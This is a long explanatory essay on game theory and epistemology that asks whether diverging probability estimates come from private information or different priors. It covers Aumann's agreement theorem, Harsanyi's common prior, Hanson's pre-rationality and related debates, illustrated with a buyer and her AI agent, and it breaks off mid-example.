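# Private information or different priors: how to read diverging probability estimates in games with AI agents

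## Priors, information and the two readings of a disagreement

A Bayesian agent expresses its uncertainty in probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Two Bayesian agents will often give the same event different probabilities. One may have evidence that the other lacks, which game theorists call private information. Or they may have seen the same evidence but started from different probabilities, called priors. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether rational agents can have different priors. The question now matters in practice because people ask AI systems for estimates, negotiate against them and let them make decisions.

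Suppose a buyer puts the probability that a supplier will deliver on time at 0.5, and an AI agent that works for her puts it at 0.8. How far, if at all, she should move toward 0.8 depends on how the agent arrived at that estimate, which she cannot infer from the number alone.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 0.5 is even odds (1:1) and 0.8 is 4:1. For any Bayesian agent,

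posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the agent holds before it conditions on its own evidence, and the posterior is the probability it holds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false.

A report of 0.8 fixes the product at 4 and leaves both factors open. The buyer can use only the likelihood ratio, since that is where the things the agent saw and she did not come in. She has starting odds of her own and no need of the agent's. So she should divide the agent's prior out of its report and multiply her own odds by what remains:

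her new odds = her old odds × (the agent's reported odds ÷ the agent's prior odds)

| The agent's prior odds | Likelihood ratio of its evidence | The agent's report | Where the buyer should go from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 4:1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2:1 | 2:1 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| 4:1 | 1:1 (no evidence) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8:1 | 1:2 | 0.8 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the agent began very confident in the supplier and then saw discouraging evidence. Its report is still well above the buyer's estimate, but she should lower her estimate, moving it further from the agent's.

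All this assumes that the buyer accepts the agent's view of how strong its evidence is, and that the evidence is independent of hers given whether the supplier delivers (if both have read the same shipping notice, she would count it twice). It also assumes that the agent really believes 0.8. An agent's reported estimate, the probability it states, may differ from the one it acts on.

An analyst also has some freedom in where to draw the line between prior and evidence. A model is trained on a great deal of text before anyone asks it about suppliers. If that text is part of the model's prior, a buyer should ignore a report of 0.8 from a model that has looked at nothing about this supplier, but if the text counts as evidence she hasn't seen, she should give the report some weight.

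### Types, states and partitions

The standard setting for these questions is the Bayesian game, which Harsanyi (1967) introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, the first of three papers that appeared in 1967 and 1968. Harsanyi wanted to analyse games whose players do not fully know the rules. His example was two firms that compete on price, each ignorant of the other's costs. Modelling the firms' expectations directly quickly becomes unmanageable, because firm 1's price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, and so on without end.

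Harsanyi replaced the tower of beliefs about beliefs with a single lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that all the players know. Each player learns only its own type and works out what to believe about the others by conditioning the distribution on it. The players now know the rules but not the types drawn for the others, much as in a card game.

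A type is everything a player privately knows and believes, treated as one variable. In Harsanyi's notation it has two components: what the player knows about the payoffs, and the parameters of the player's own subjective probabilities. A type therefore doesn't separate information from opinion. Harsanyi separated them with a further assumption, which he called consistency. It requires that every player i's beliefs about the others follow from conditioning the same distribution R* on that player's type cᵢ. Economists now call this the common prior assumption. Under it, all agents' beliefs come from one shared prior, so any differences come from information. Harsanyi made this assumption for most of the three papers, but he also extended the theory to players whose beliefs fit no single R*, so it allowed for both kinds of disagreement from the start.

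Types have an equivalent in terms of states of the world. Bonanno (2015), whose textbook explains how to convert either description into the other, finds states simpler and more elegant, and for the theory of disagreement they are certainly more convenient. A state ω is a full description of everything relevant, including who has learned what. Each agent has an information partition, a division of the possible states into groups (cells) that the agent cannot tell apart. When ω is the true state, agent i learns only that the truth lies in the cell Πᵢ(ω) that contains it. With a prior P, the agent's posterior for an event E is

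P(E | Πᵢ(ω)) = P(E ∩ Πᵢ(ω)) ÷ P(Πᵢ(ω))

which is the share of the cell's prior probability that falls on states where E is true. An agent knows E if every state in its cell is one where E is true.

Agents can disagree because they have different private information, represented by different partitions Πᵢ, or because they have different priors P.

In the model, the agents also know one another's partitions. This assumption is weaker than it looks, as Liang (2022) shows in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. If agent 1 is unsure whether agent 2 has learned some fact, we can split each state into two copies, one where agent 2 has learned it and one where agent 2 has not. Agent 1's uncertainty about agent 2 then becomes ordinary uncertainty about the state.

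### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of the concept in 1967 and David Lewis the first full philosophical one in 1969. If the buyer and the AI agent share a prior, then, they cannot remain at 0.5 and 0.8 after each has heard the other, so long as their posteriors are common knowledge.

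The proof replaces the endless chain of "knows that" with a set of states, M. A state belongs to M if it can be reached from the true state by a series of steps, each between two states that at least one of the agents cannot tell apart. Liang pictures an ant that walks along the cells of one partition and hops across to the other, and M contains every state the ant can reach. An event is common knowledge exactly when it is true at every state in M.

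Now let p be the shared prior, and let it be common knowledge that agent A's posterior for E is q₁ and agent B's is q₂. The set M consists of whole cells of A's partition, C₁, C₂ and so on, which do not overlap. Because A's posterior is common knowledge, A would hold q₁ in every one of these cells, so for each of them

p(E ∩ Cⱼ) = q₁ × p(Cⱼ)

Adding up over the cells gives p(E ∩ M) = q₁ × p(M). M also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same addition for B gives p(E ∩ M) = q₂ × p(M). Since p(M) is greater than zero, q₁ = q₂.

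Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework, and published it with some diffidence. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that in 1977 neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe Aumann's paper.

The proof uses the shared prior only in its last step. If the agents have separate priors, p₁ and p₂, the same addition shows that A's posterior equals p₁(E | M) and B's equals p₂(E | M), which need not be equal. So two Bayesians whose differing posteriors are common knowledge must have started from different priors. Agents with different priors can still happen to agree about one event, so establishing a common prior requires looking at the bets they would accept across all their beliefs.

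Aumann argued that methods for bringing experts' probabilities together make sense if the experts are in effect exchanging information, but not if their differences lie in "innate" priors. People often respect each other's opinions and still disagree strongly, but Aumann thought this was inconclusive evidence of different priors, because each may suspect the other of a systematic error in calculating the posterior, of the sort that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. The theorem covers agents who condition correctly. To someone who sees only its final number, an AI agent that misjudges the strength of its own evidence would look much like one with a peculiar prior.

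### Four states and an exchange of announcements

Common knowledge is a stronger requirement than each agent knowing the other's probability estimate. Aumann showed this with an example of four equally likely states, 1 to 4. The event E is {1, 4}. Agent A's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and agent B's is {1, 2, 3}, {4}. The true state is 1.

A learns that the state is 1 or 2. One of those two states is in E, so A's posterior is 1/2. B learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Of these, only state 1 is in E, so B's posterior is 1/3. B's posterior would be 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2, so A knows it. A's posterior would be 1/2 in every state, so B knows it too. A and B therefore disagree even though they share a prior and know each other's posteriors.

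This example does not contradict the theorem, because B's posterior is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, A would have the cell {3, 4} and would consider it possible that B had seen {4} and was certain of E. So B does not know that A knows that B's posterior is 1/3. The ant can get from 1 to 3 inside B's cell and from 3 to 4 inside A's, so M is the whole set of states, and B's posterior is not constant on M.

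If the two now state their posteriors in turn, the gap closes. Under Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's rule, the listener removes from their own cell every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number.

A speaks first and says 1/2. A would have said so in any state, so B can strike nothing.

B says 1/3. In state 4 B would have said 1, so both now know that the state is not 4. A had already excluded state 4, so A's cell is still {1, 2}. If the state had been 3, A would have been left with only {3}, and A's estimate would have dropped to 0.

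A says 1/2 again, but this time B learns something from it, because in state 3 A would have said 0. B rules out state 3, is left with {1, 2}, and says 1/2.

Both are at 1/2, and no further announcement would move either of them. The whole exchange, for each state that might have been the true one, runs like this:

| True state | A | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
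| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B's estimate rose from 1/3 to 1/2 although B never heard what A had seen. Hearing A give the same number twice was enough, because B knew A's partition and the prior behind that number.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and finite partitions will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing and revising their posteriors. According to Liang, this takes fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cells in the two partitions.

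However, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any n, two agents can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree at the nth. In Liang's smaller example, which has nine states, Bob starts at 1/3 and Carly at 1/2. They announce the same estimates twice, and then Carly drops to 1/3, solely because she can infer from Bob's unchanged estimate which cell he is in. Repeated disagreement over a few rounds is therefore poor evidence that two agents started from different priors.

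Agents can also agree without having used all of their joint evidence. Keep the four states and the event {1, 4}, but let B's partition be {1, 3}, {2, 4}. If the true state is 1, both agents immediately say 1/2 and have nothing further to discuss. If they had compared their evidence directly, they would have seen that only state 1 is in both cells, so E is certain. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare. According to them, with probability 1 the agents need only a single step to reach the number they would have reached by pooling their information. The exceptions depend on coincidences like this one, where an agent would announce the same number whatever it had seen.

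### How much a single number conveys

Even when agents certainly share a prior, one announcement can leave much unknown about what the other has seen. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Both agents start by treating every bias as equally likely, and they estimate the probability that the next toss comes up heads. After each privately sees some tosses, one agent's estimate is 2/3 and the other's is 1/3. If each knows that the other saw exactly one toss, both can infer that there was one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2.

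If neither agent knows how many tosses the other saw, the announced probabilities may not be enough for them to pool their evidence. With this prior, an agent who has seen h heads in n tosses gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), so one head in one toss yields 2/3, and so do three heads in four. If an agent who has seen three heads in four tosses hears the other announce 1/3, the other may have seen a single tail, which makes the pooled record three heads in five tosses and the probability 4/7. Or the other may have seen one head in four tosses, which makes the pooled record four heads in eight and the probability 1/2. The agent needs a view on which is likelier, and may reasonably lean towards its own observations in the meantime. Aumann's theorem implies that the two will agree if they keep announcing their estimates, though not necessarily after the first announcement.

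The coin example also shows why the odds rule needs its independence condition. The agent at 2/3 has odds of 2:1, and a report of 1/3 from a prior of 1/2 implies a likelihood ratio of 1:2. Multiplying them gives odds of 1:1, or a probability of 1/2, however the other agent arrived at its number. This is wrong in the single-tail case because all the tosses come from one coin whose bias neither agent knows, so they are not independent of each other given the outcome of the next toss.

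Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), argue that under a common prior, another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", powerful enough to remove any disagreement that comes from differing information. This is true at the end of a full exchange, but a single estimate heard once conveys much less of what the person knows.

A good track record is also not enough reason to adopt another agent's estimate. An agent is calibrated if a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out true. Both agents in Aumann's four-state example are calibrated. A always opens with 1/2, and E is true in half the states. B opens with 1/3 in three states, one of which belongs to E, and with 1 in the fourth, where E is certain. Yet their opening estimates differ in all four states. When A hears B's 1/3, A should stay at 1/2 if the true state is 1 or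 2 and go to 0 if it is 3. A should never adopt B's 1/3, so simply taking over another agent's estimate requires stricter conditions than calibration.

Over a long series of conversations, a suitable kind of calibration brings the parties close to agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) considers a human and a model that exchange predictions in several rounds each day. Both meet a condition called conversation calibration, which applies to the predictions made in each round. If they meet it closely enough, their predictions come within a small distance of each other after a few rounds on all but a small fraction of days, and the squared error of their predictions falls with each round they need. The premises concern how the predictions fare over many days and do not mention priors, so this sort of agreement does not show that the human and the model started with the same prior.

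## The case that rational agents share a prior

The Harsanyi doctrine is economists' name for the view that rational agents must share a prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes it as the position that people are "created equal" in their probability assessments until they receive information. On this view, if the buyer stays at 0.5 and the AI agent at 0.8, either they have different evidence or one of them has made a mistake.

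Harsanyi expected all the players' beliefs to derive from a single distribution, R*. In his pricing example, a real and partly random social process determined the firms' costs, financial resources and means of getting information. He imagined an outside observer who knows exactly what the players know in common. The observer cannot predict the players' types but can assign them a joint probability distribution, which is R*. Each player knows what the observer knows and also its own type, so its beliefs should be R* conditioned on that type. Harsanyi added that it is often convenient to treat subjective probabilities as personal estimates of objective frequencies. On that reading, all the players are estimating the same frequencies.

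In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi showed that R* is essentially unique when it exists. He also advised analysts to use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to. One can follow this modelling advice without thinking that players with inconsistent beliefs are irrational.

The weakest part of the argument is the observer, because two observers with the same information could still settle on different distributions unless the information determines what to believe. Aumann rules this out with a principle he stated in 1998, which Lederman quotes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*: "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". If we take away everything that two agents have separately learned, they have the same information, so by this principle they must have the same beliefs.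 Faruk Gul disputed the principle that year, and Aumann replied.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain why many people find the principle attractive. If two jurors have heard the same testimony, it would be disturbing if their verdicts depended on personal characteristics unrelated to the crime. Most people also accept the principle for one person over time. When someone learns a new fact, we expect their later beliefs to equal their earlier ones conditioned on that fact, which means their earlier and later selves share a prior.

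If a person must keep the same prior over time because their earlier self is the immediate cause of their later one, and if conception is a causal link of the same kind, then parents and children must also share a prior, and so must everyone with a common ancestor. Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that most people do not extend the requirement this far. A defender of different priors can answer that one person has to carry out plans over time and would undermine them by switching priors halfway, while two people do not need this kind of unity.

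### Priors as free parameters

Another argument for the common prior concerns what happens to explanation without it. Run the odds rule backwards, and some prior will fit almost any report:

prior odds = reported odds ÷ likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent has seen evidence that is 100 times more probable if the supplier will be late than if it will be on time, and still reports a probability of 0.8 for on-time delivery. Its odds are now 4:1, so its prior odds must have been 4 ÷ (1/100) = 400:1, a probability of about 0.998. That prior is odd, but it breaks no rule of probability. An economist who may choose priors freely can explain any trade, bid or refusal by giving the agent a prior under which it made sense. With a common prior, the economist has to say what the agent might have learned, and others can check whether the agent could have learned it.

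Cowen and Hanson argue that anyone who thinks some beliefs are irrational has to rule out some priors. Evidence rarely settles a disputed question with certainty, so if any prior could be rational, almost any belief could be too.

However, this shows only that we need some restriction, and requiring agents to share the whole prior is the strictest one. A milder rule would require priors to agree with known physical chances, such as those of a fair die. Economists also let utilities differ greatly from person to person. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they have been unwilling to let probabilities be truly personal too, since the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

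Choices alone don't separate probabilities from utilities. An agent that gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.5 acts exactly like one that gives it 0.8, if the second agent's utilities are 5/8 times the first's when delivery is on time and 5/2 times the first's when it is late, because the products of probability and utility are then the same. One could therefore assume a common prior in every model and put all differences into utilities. In a 2018 blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Robin Hanson points out that the same method makes it equally harmless to assume different priors. He thinks this doesn't settle whether rational agents share a prior, because calling an event unlikely is different from saying that its consequences matter little.

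Betting provides a further argument for a common prior. De Finetti showed that an agent whose betting odds violate the axioms of probability can be led into a certain loss. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau) extends the requirement of avoiding certain loss to a group of players and uses it to reconcile the common prior assumption with subjective probability. Suppose a buyer puts the probability that a supplier delivers on time at 0.5 and her AI agent puts it at 0.8, even after each has heard the other. An outsider can buy from her, for 0.55, a ticket that pays 1 if the supplier delivers on time, and sell the same ticket to her agent for 0.75. The buyer and her agent each expect to gain 0.05, but the outsider keeps 0.20 whatever happens. Since the agent is spending the buyer's money, she bears the combined loss and has good reason to avoid it. Two rival firms don't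 share their money, and it is hard to see why either should give up its prior to protect their combined wealth.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

None of these arguments explains what is wrong with an agent that has an unusual prior, knows it, and sees no reason to change. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to show that such an agent has a problem with its own beliefs about where its prior came from. Some origins discredit a prior. If you learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back.

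In the standard model, an agent's prior does not vary across states, so no agent can be uncertain which prior it has or assign a probability to having received a different one. Hanson therefore places this model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model pairs an ordinary state ω with an assignment p = (p₁, …, p_N) that specifies which prior each of the N agents receives.

For each agent i, Hanson then imagines a pre-agent who does not yet know which priors anyone will receive. The pre-agent's probabilities over these pairs are the pre-prior, qᵢ. It represents what agent i would consider reasonable to believe about the process that assigns priors. He doesn't assume that all agents have the same pre-prior.

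He adds one requirement, the pre-rationality condition. For every event E and every possible assignment of priors,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

In words, if the pre-agent learns who received which priors, its probability for E must be the one that agent i's own prior gives.

The results follow from looking at the right-hand side, which contains pᵢ and nobody else's prior. Once the pre-agent knows pᵢ, it can learn nothing more about E from the other agents' priors. But it does learn about E from pᵢ. Averaging the condition over everything the others might have received gives

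qᵢ(E | pᵢ) = pᵢ(E)

so a pre-agent told only that its agent will start at 0.8 must itself move to 0.8. The agent has to believe that its own prior would have been higher only in situations where the event really was more likely.

Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 have priors P and P′, and that agent 1 thinks E would have been just as likely if the two had been swapped:

q₁(E | p₁ = P, p₂ = P′) = q₁(E | p₁ = P′, p₂ = P)

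The pre-rationality condition makes the left side equal to P(E) and the right side equal to P′(E), so the two priors agree about E. An agent that thinks a swap would have made no difference to E cannot think its prior for E differs from the other agent's.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who know the same cosmological data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to different priors, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely. Each must also believe that his colleague's prior is related to the size of the universe only insofar as it varies with his own. Ordinary genetics doesn't support either belief. If there are genes for optimism, siblings inherit them independently and with equal chances, and those chances have no connection with cosmology. Hanson makes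 a similar argument about children who pick up attitudes by copying adults.

This is why different priors "require origin disputes". Agents who satisfy the condition and agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. An agent that keeps an unusual prior has to believe, in the words of Hanson's 2018 post, that "my prior had special origins".

We learned about genetics in the course of our lives, so a pre-agent with no experience couldn't know it. Hanson deals with this by conditioning both sides on background information B:

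qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N, B) = pᵢ(E | B)

The results then hold for someone who already accepts Mendel's rules.

If the buyer's agent has seen nothing about this supplier and its 0.8 is pure prior, she should stay at 0.5 under the odds rule. To also satisfy Hanson's condition, she must believe that, given her own prior, the agent was no more likely to start at 0.8 if the supplier is going to deliver than if it is not. This is easy to believe if the developer typed in the number at random, but much harder if it comes from a model trained on a large body of text, some of it about suppliers. If she thinks training captured information about the world that she lacks, she should treat the model's starting point as evidence.

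The symmetry between siblings is also missing here. A person and an AI model acquire their starting beliefs by quite different processes, and the person could reasonably think that one process is more accurate than the other. Hanson's condition alone therefore doesn't establish that they share a prior. However, it doesn't allow her to believe that the model's prior has some accuracy of its own and still ignore what it implies.

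### A prior chosen by the toss of a coin

Wei Dai, who wrote two online commentaries on Hanson's paper, supplied a worked numerical example, which the paper lacks. In the example, a programmer builds an AI that has beliefs about a coin toss, A, which will happen after the AI is built. The programmer gives the AI either an optimistic prior, O, which assigns heads on A a probability of 0.6, or a pessimistic prior, P, which assigns it 0.4. The programmer chooses between them by tossing a second coin, B, which is unrelated to A.

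Suppose B selects the optimistic prior and the programmer tells the AI how this happened. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the AI needs a pre-prior q with

q(A heads | O) = 0.6 and q(A heads | P) = 0.4

If q treats the coins as independent, learning which prior B selected cannot change the probability that A lands heads. Both left-hand sides then equal q(A heads), which would have to be both 0.6 and 0.4, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if B is biased, as long as both priors remain possible.

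The AI can satisfy the condition only by treating the coins as correlated. If B is fair, the joint probabilities have to be these:

| | A heads | A tails |
|---|---|---|
| B selects O | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B selects P | 0.20 | 0.30 |

On these numbers, if A is going to land heads, there is a 60% chance that B selected the optimistic prior. The AI would have to believe this even though it knows the programmer used an unrelated coin.

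With two AIs, the asymmetry that Hanson describes appears as well. Let the programmer give a second AI its prior by a third independent coin. The chance of heads that each AI's pre-prior must contain is then:

| First AI receives | Second AI receives | First AI's pre-prior for heads | Second AI's pre-prior for heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| O | P | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| P | O | 0.4 | 0.6 |
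| P | P | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each AI's probability for A depends only on the prior it received. Each therefore has to treat the coin that chose its own prior as evidence about A, and the coin that chose the other's prior as irrelevant. Neither has any grounds for this distinction, because both know the programmer treated them alike.

Dai took the example as an objection. As he understood it, an agent can be pre-rational only if it believes that the process that created it was rational, and sometimes that belief is plainly false. Hanson replied that he did not see pre-rationality as closely tied to having a rational creator. The point, he said, was to take account of the information in how one was created.

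In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski argues that Dai was attacking a position Hanson did not quite hold. On Demski's reading, Hanson wants an agent that learns of an arbitrary influence on its prior to correct for it, not to persuade itself that B tracks A. After correcting, the agent can regard any remaining influences as rational. Demski agrees that something is wrong with an AI that knows its 0.6 came from a coin flip and doesn't change it, even though the AI violates no law of probability.

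### The lottery for AI kits

A reader of Dai's commentary put a harder case to Hanson. A lottery distributes kits for building AIs, and each ticket carries three digits, so any ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Rational Riana wins a kit and builds an AI that correctly gives every lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the draw had gone differently, Superstitious Sally would have won the kit. She thinks that tickets she holds are especially lucky, and her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

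Riana's AI knows all this. To satisfy the condition, it would have to believe that in the cases where Sally won the kit, her next ticket had a 1/10 chance. But it thinks that Sally's AI would have been wrong. So Riana's AI is not pre-rational, although it seems to have made no mistake.

Hanson accepted this. By his definition, an agent is not pre-rational if it thinks, however reasonably, that a crazy programmer would have left it with crazy beliefs. He said his main purpose was to support the narrower claim that sane people who commonly believe one another to be sane do not agree to disagree. He wrote the paper to counter the reply that such people can reasonably have different priors.

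Conceding that Riana's AI can fail the condition and still be rational means giving up the condition as a general requirement of rationality. We then need some other way to decide which possible priors count as sane, because Sally's AI could fail the condition in the same way. If Sally's AI thinks her next ticket has a 1/10 chance of winning regardless of who won the kit, it will regard the 1/1,000 that Riana would have programmed as a mistake, and anyone else who defends an unusual prior can likewise claim to be in Riana's position.

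Hanson's argument therefore works best against agents who admit they have no objection to how the other's prior arose. Examples are Dai's coin and a pair of siblings who differ only in an inherited tendency to optimism.

### What an agent that fails the condition should do

An obvious repair for Dai's AI, replacing its prior with whatever the pre-prior implies, changes nothing if the AI forms its pre-prior from its current beliefs. Under those beliefs, A has a 0.6 chance of heads and is independent of B, so when the AI conditions on having received O, it gets 0.6, the prior it started with. The condition fails only in the case that did not happen, where the AI would have received P and the pre-prior would still give 0.6.

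It is tempting to say that the AI should move to 0.5, halfway between the two priors it might have received. There is an argument for this from accuracy, which a participant in the discussion under Demski's post gave in general terms. Let the true chance of heads be θ. An AI that receives 0.6 or 0.4 at random has an expected squared error of

½(θ − 0.6)² + ½(θ − 0.4)² = (θ − 0.5)² + 0.01

while an AI at 0.5 has an error of (θ − 0.5)². The average does better by 0.01, whatever θ is.

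But this calculation takes the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know which prior the AI will receive. An AI that already believes the chance is 0.6 expects to lose accuracy by moving to 0.5. To be persuaded, it would have to adopt the pre-agent's point of view, and Demski doubts that an argument from there gives it any reason to move. A pre-prior is an extrapolation that we add to the agent's beliefs to state the condition, not something the agent has.

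Demski also considers a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. Its designer can set its probabilities so that, when it finds evidence that a ray has struck a particular memory cell, it discounts the belief stored there and repairs itself. The robot seems to reach pre-rationality by updating on B, which here is the news of the ray. This works because the designer planned for such news, which Dai's programmer did not do. Neither Hanson's paper nor Demski specifies what a prior must be like for news about its origins to correct it.

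Demski raises a further difficulty about values. If two people find that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance, it seems reasonable for them to do something like average those beliefs. It doesn't seem reasonable for them to average their preferences, even though chance may have produced those too. The line between beliefs and preferences is somewhat fuzzy, so the argument needs a reason to apply to beliefs but not to preferences.

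Hanson thought it was too much to ask for a procedure that explains how to become fully rational from any starting point. He regarded pre-rationality as one more constraint on a slowly growing list. Demski compares the paper to Nash's first proposal of an equilibrium, which did not explain how players would reach it. That seems fair for a first paper. But Dai's AI is already a perfectly good Bayesian, so the question is about one well-defined case. Demski thinks a lasting failure to answer it would count against pre-rationality.

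### Whether people's disagreements are honest

Cowen and Hanson try to avoid the question of which priors are rational by asking whether people who disagree meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people don't meet those standards. They accept that most people believe most of what they say in an argument, so by "dishonest" they don't mean lying.

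Cowen and Hanson begin from the result that honest truth-seekers with a common prior do not knowingly disagree. They argue that this result holds under weaker assumptions about common knowledge and about how well people reason, but not without the common prior. People do knowingly disagree about politics, religion, morality and one another's abilities, so their priors probably differ. But there are too many such subjects for human DNA to encode a detailed opinion on each. Cowen and Hanson propose that most of this disagreement comes from one belief people start with, that they reason better than others. Chance influences, such as mood or the way a subject was first presented, account for the rest by giving each person a different first impression, which they then trust too much.

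In support, they cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

A self-favouring prior violates what Cowen and Hanson call indexical independence. Suppose John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but also thinks he would have believed the reverse if he had been Mary. How well John reasons may depend on his intelligence and education, but it should not depend on whether "I" refers to him or to Mary. People seem to agree with this when they assess others. They object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager trusts his own view over that of better-qualified engineers. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that in most disagreements, people have self-favouring priors,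 disapprove of such priors in others, and hide their own from themselves.

They also estimate how many people could be exceptions. In their terms, people are meta-rational if they honestly seek the truth, act as if they understood the theory of disagreement, and keep to the standards that most people uphold. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other, there should be about f²CN/2 pairs who have stopped disagreeing dishonestly. With two billion people, 100 conversations each and one meta-rational person in 10,000, the formula gives 1,000 pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships. They infer that meta-rational people are extremely rare or cannot recognise one another, and they do not exempt themselves or their readers.

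The weakest step in the argument is inferring a standard for priors from people's criticisms. When we object to the judge, we may only mean that he will weigh the evidence badly, which would be a fault in his reasoning whatever his prior. Cowen and Hanson admit that few people have any view about priors. They also accept that someone could avoid their conclusion by saying that self-favouring priors are rational, provided that person stops criticising others for the beliefs those priors produce.

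## The case that rational agents may start from different priors

The opposite view usually starts from the theory of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's axioms govern one person's preferences among acts, where an act leads to a definite consequence in each state of the world. He proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and chose the act with the highest expected utility. The theory derives the prior from the person's preferences, as Frahm (2018) explains in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*.

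To measure the buyer's probability of on-time delivery, we could let her choose between winning a prize if the supplier delivers on time and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn. If she is indifferent when half the balls are red, her probability is 0.5. Her AI agent might be indifferent only when 80% are red, so its probability would be 0.8. Both can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because none of them compares one person's preferences with another's. Hédoin (2016) concludes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Savage's theory gives no reason to expect them to agree.

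Rationality might still require more than coherence. Harsanyi thought that it determines the right probabilities for a given situation, and he proposed criteria for finding them, such as simplicity and the principle of indifference. Hédoin replies that even the odds on a lottery ticket depend on a belief that the lottery is fair. Probabilities for social events are harder to settle, because what Ann should expect Bob to do depends on what he believes, including about her. If she doubts that he follows Harsanyi's criteria, following them herself may mislead her about his behaviour. A defender could say that the criteria should also determine what Ann believes about Bob, but simplicity and indifference seem unable to settle that much.

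### Morris on the economists' reasons

Economists have mostly defended the common prior on practical grounds, according to Hédoin, who draws on Morris. Their best-known argument is that without it a model can produce any result. Hellman quotes Samuelson's 2004 version, in which different priors allow enough freedom to generate "virtually any outcome".

Morris denied this, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows him in looking for results that hold when priors differ. He has a point. In the previous section, explaining one agent's report required prior odds of 400:1. An economist who gives the agent those odds must keep them when the evidence changes, so if the agent had instead seen evidence that favoured on-time delivery by 2:1, it would have had to report odds of 800:1. The theory becomes empty only if the economist picks a new prior for each report. A theory with a common prior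 becomes empty in much the same way if the economist invents a new private signal for each report. In fact, if two agents' priors give positive probability to the same states, some model with a common prior will reproduce their beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to any finite level.

Others propose keeping the common prior and treating apparent differences in priors as differences in utility or as mistakes. Hédoin finds this arbitrary because economists already let preferences vary from person to person.

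Morris held that rational people who follow Bayes' rule and have the same information can still hold different beliefs. He did not think this justified every prior. *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* (Halpern and Kets, 2014) quotes him as willing to use unexplained differences "only when we can imagine an origin for the differences in beliefs". This is a much weaker requirement than Hanson's, because the economist needs a plausible story about how the priors came to differ, but the agent need not believe that its own prior had a better origin than anyone else's.

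Hédoin also cites financial markets. Traders with a common prior should take another trader's eagerness to sell as bad news about the asset, so purely speculative trade should stop. Yet such trade is common. This is evidence that traders either have different priors or make mistakes, so it doesn't show whether rational agents must share a prior.

### A prior stage that never took place

Faruk Gul's objection was to a 1987 theorem by Aumann, which showed that Bayesian players with a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over everyone's choices in which no player who learns their own part would gain by choosing differently.

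In Hédoin's example game, Ann and Bob each either yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither yields, both get 0. Standing firm has a higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the chance that the other will yield is above 1/2.

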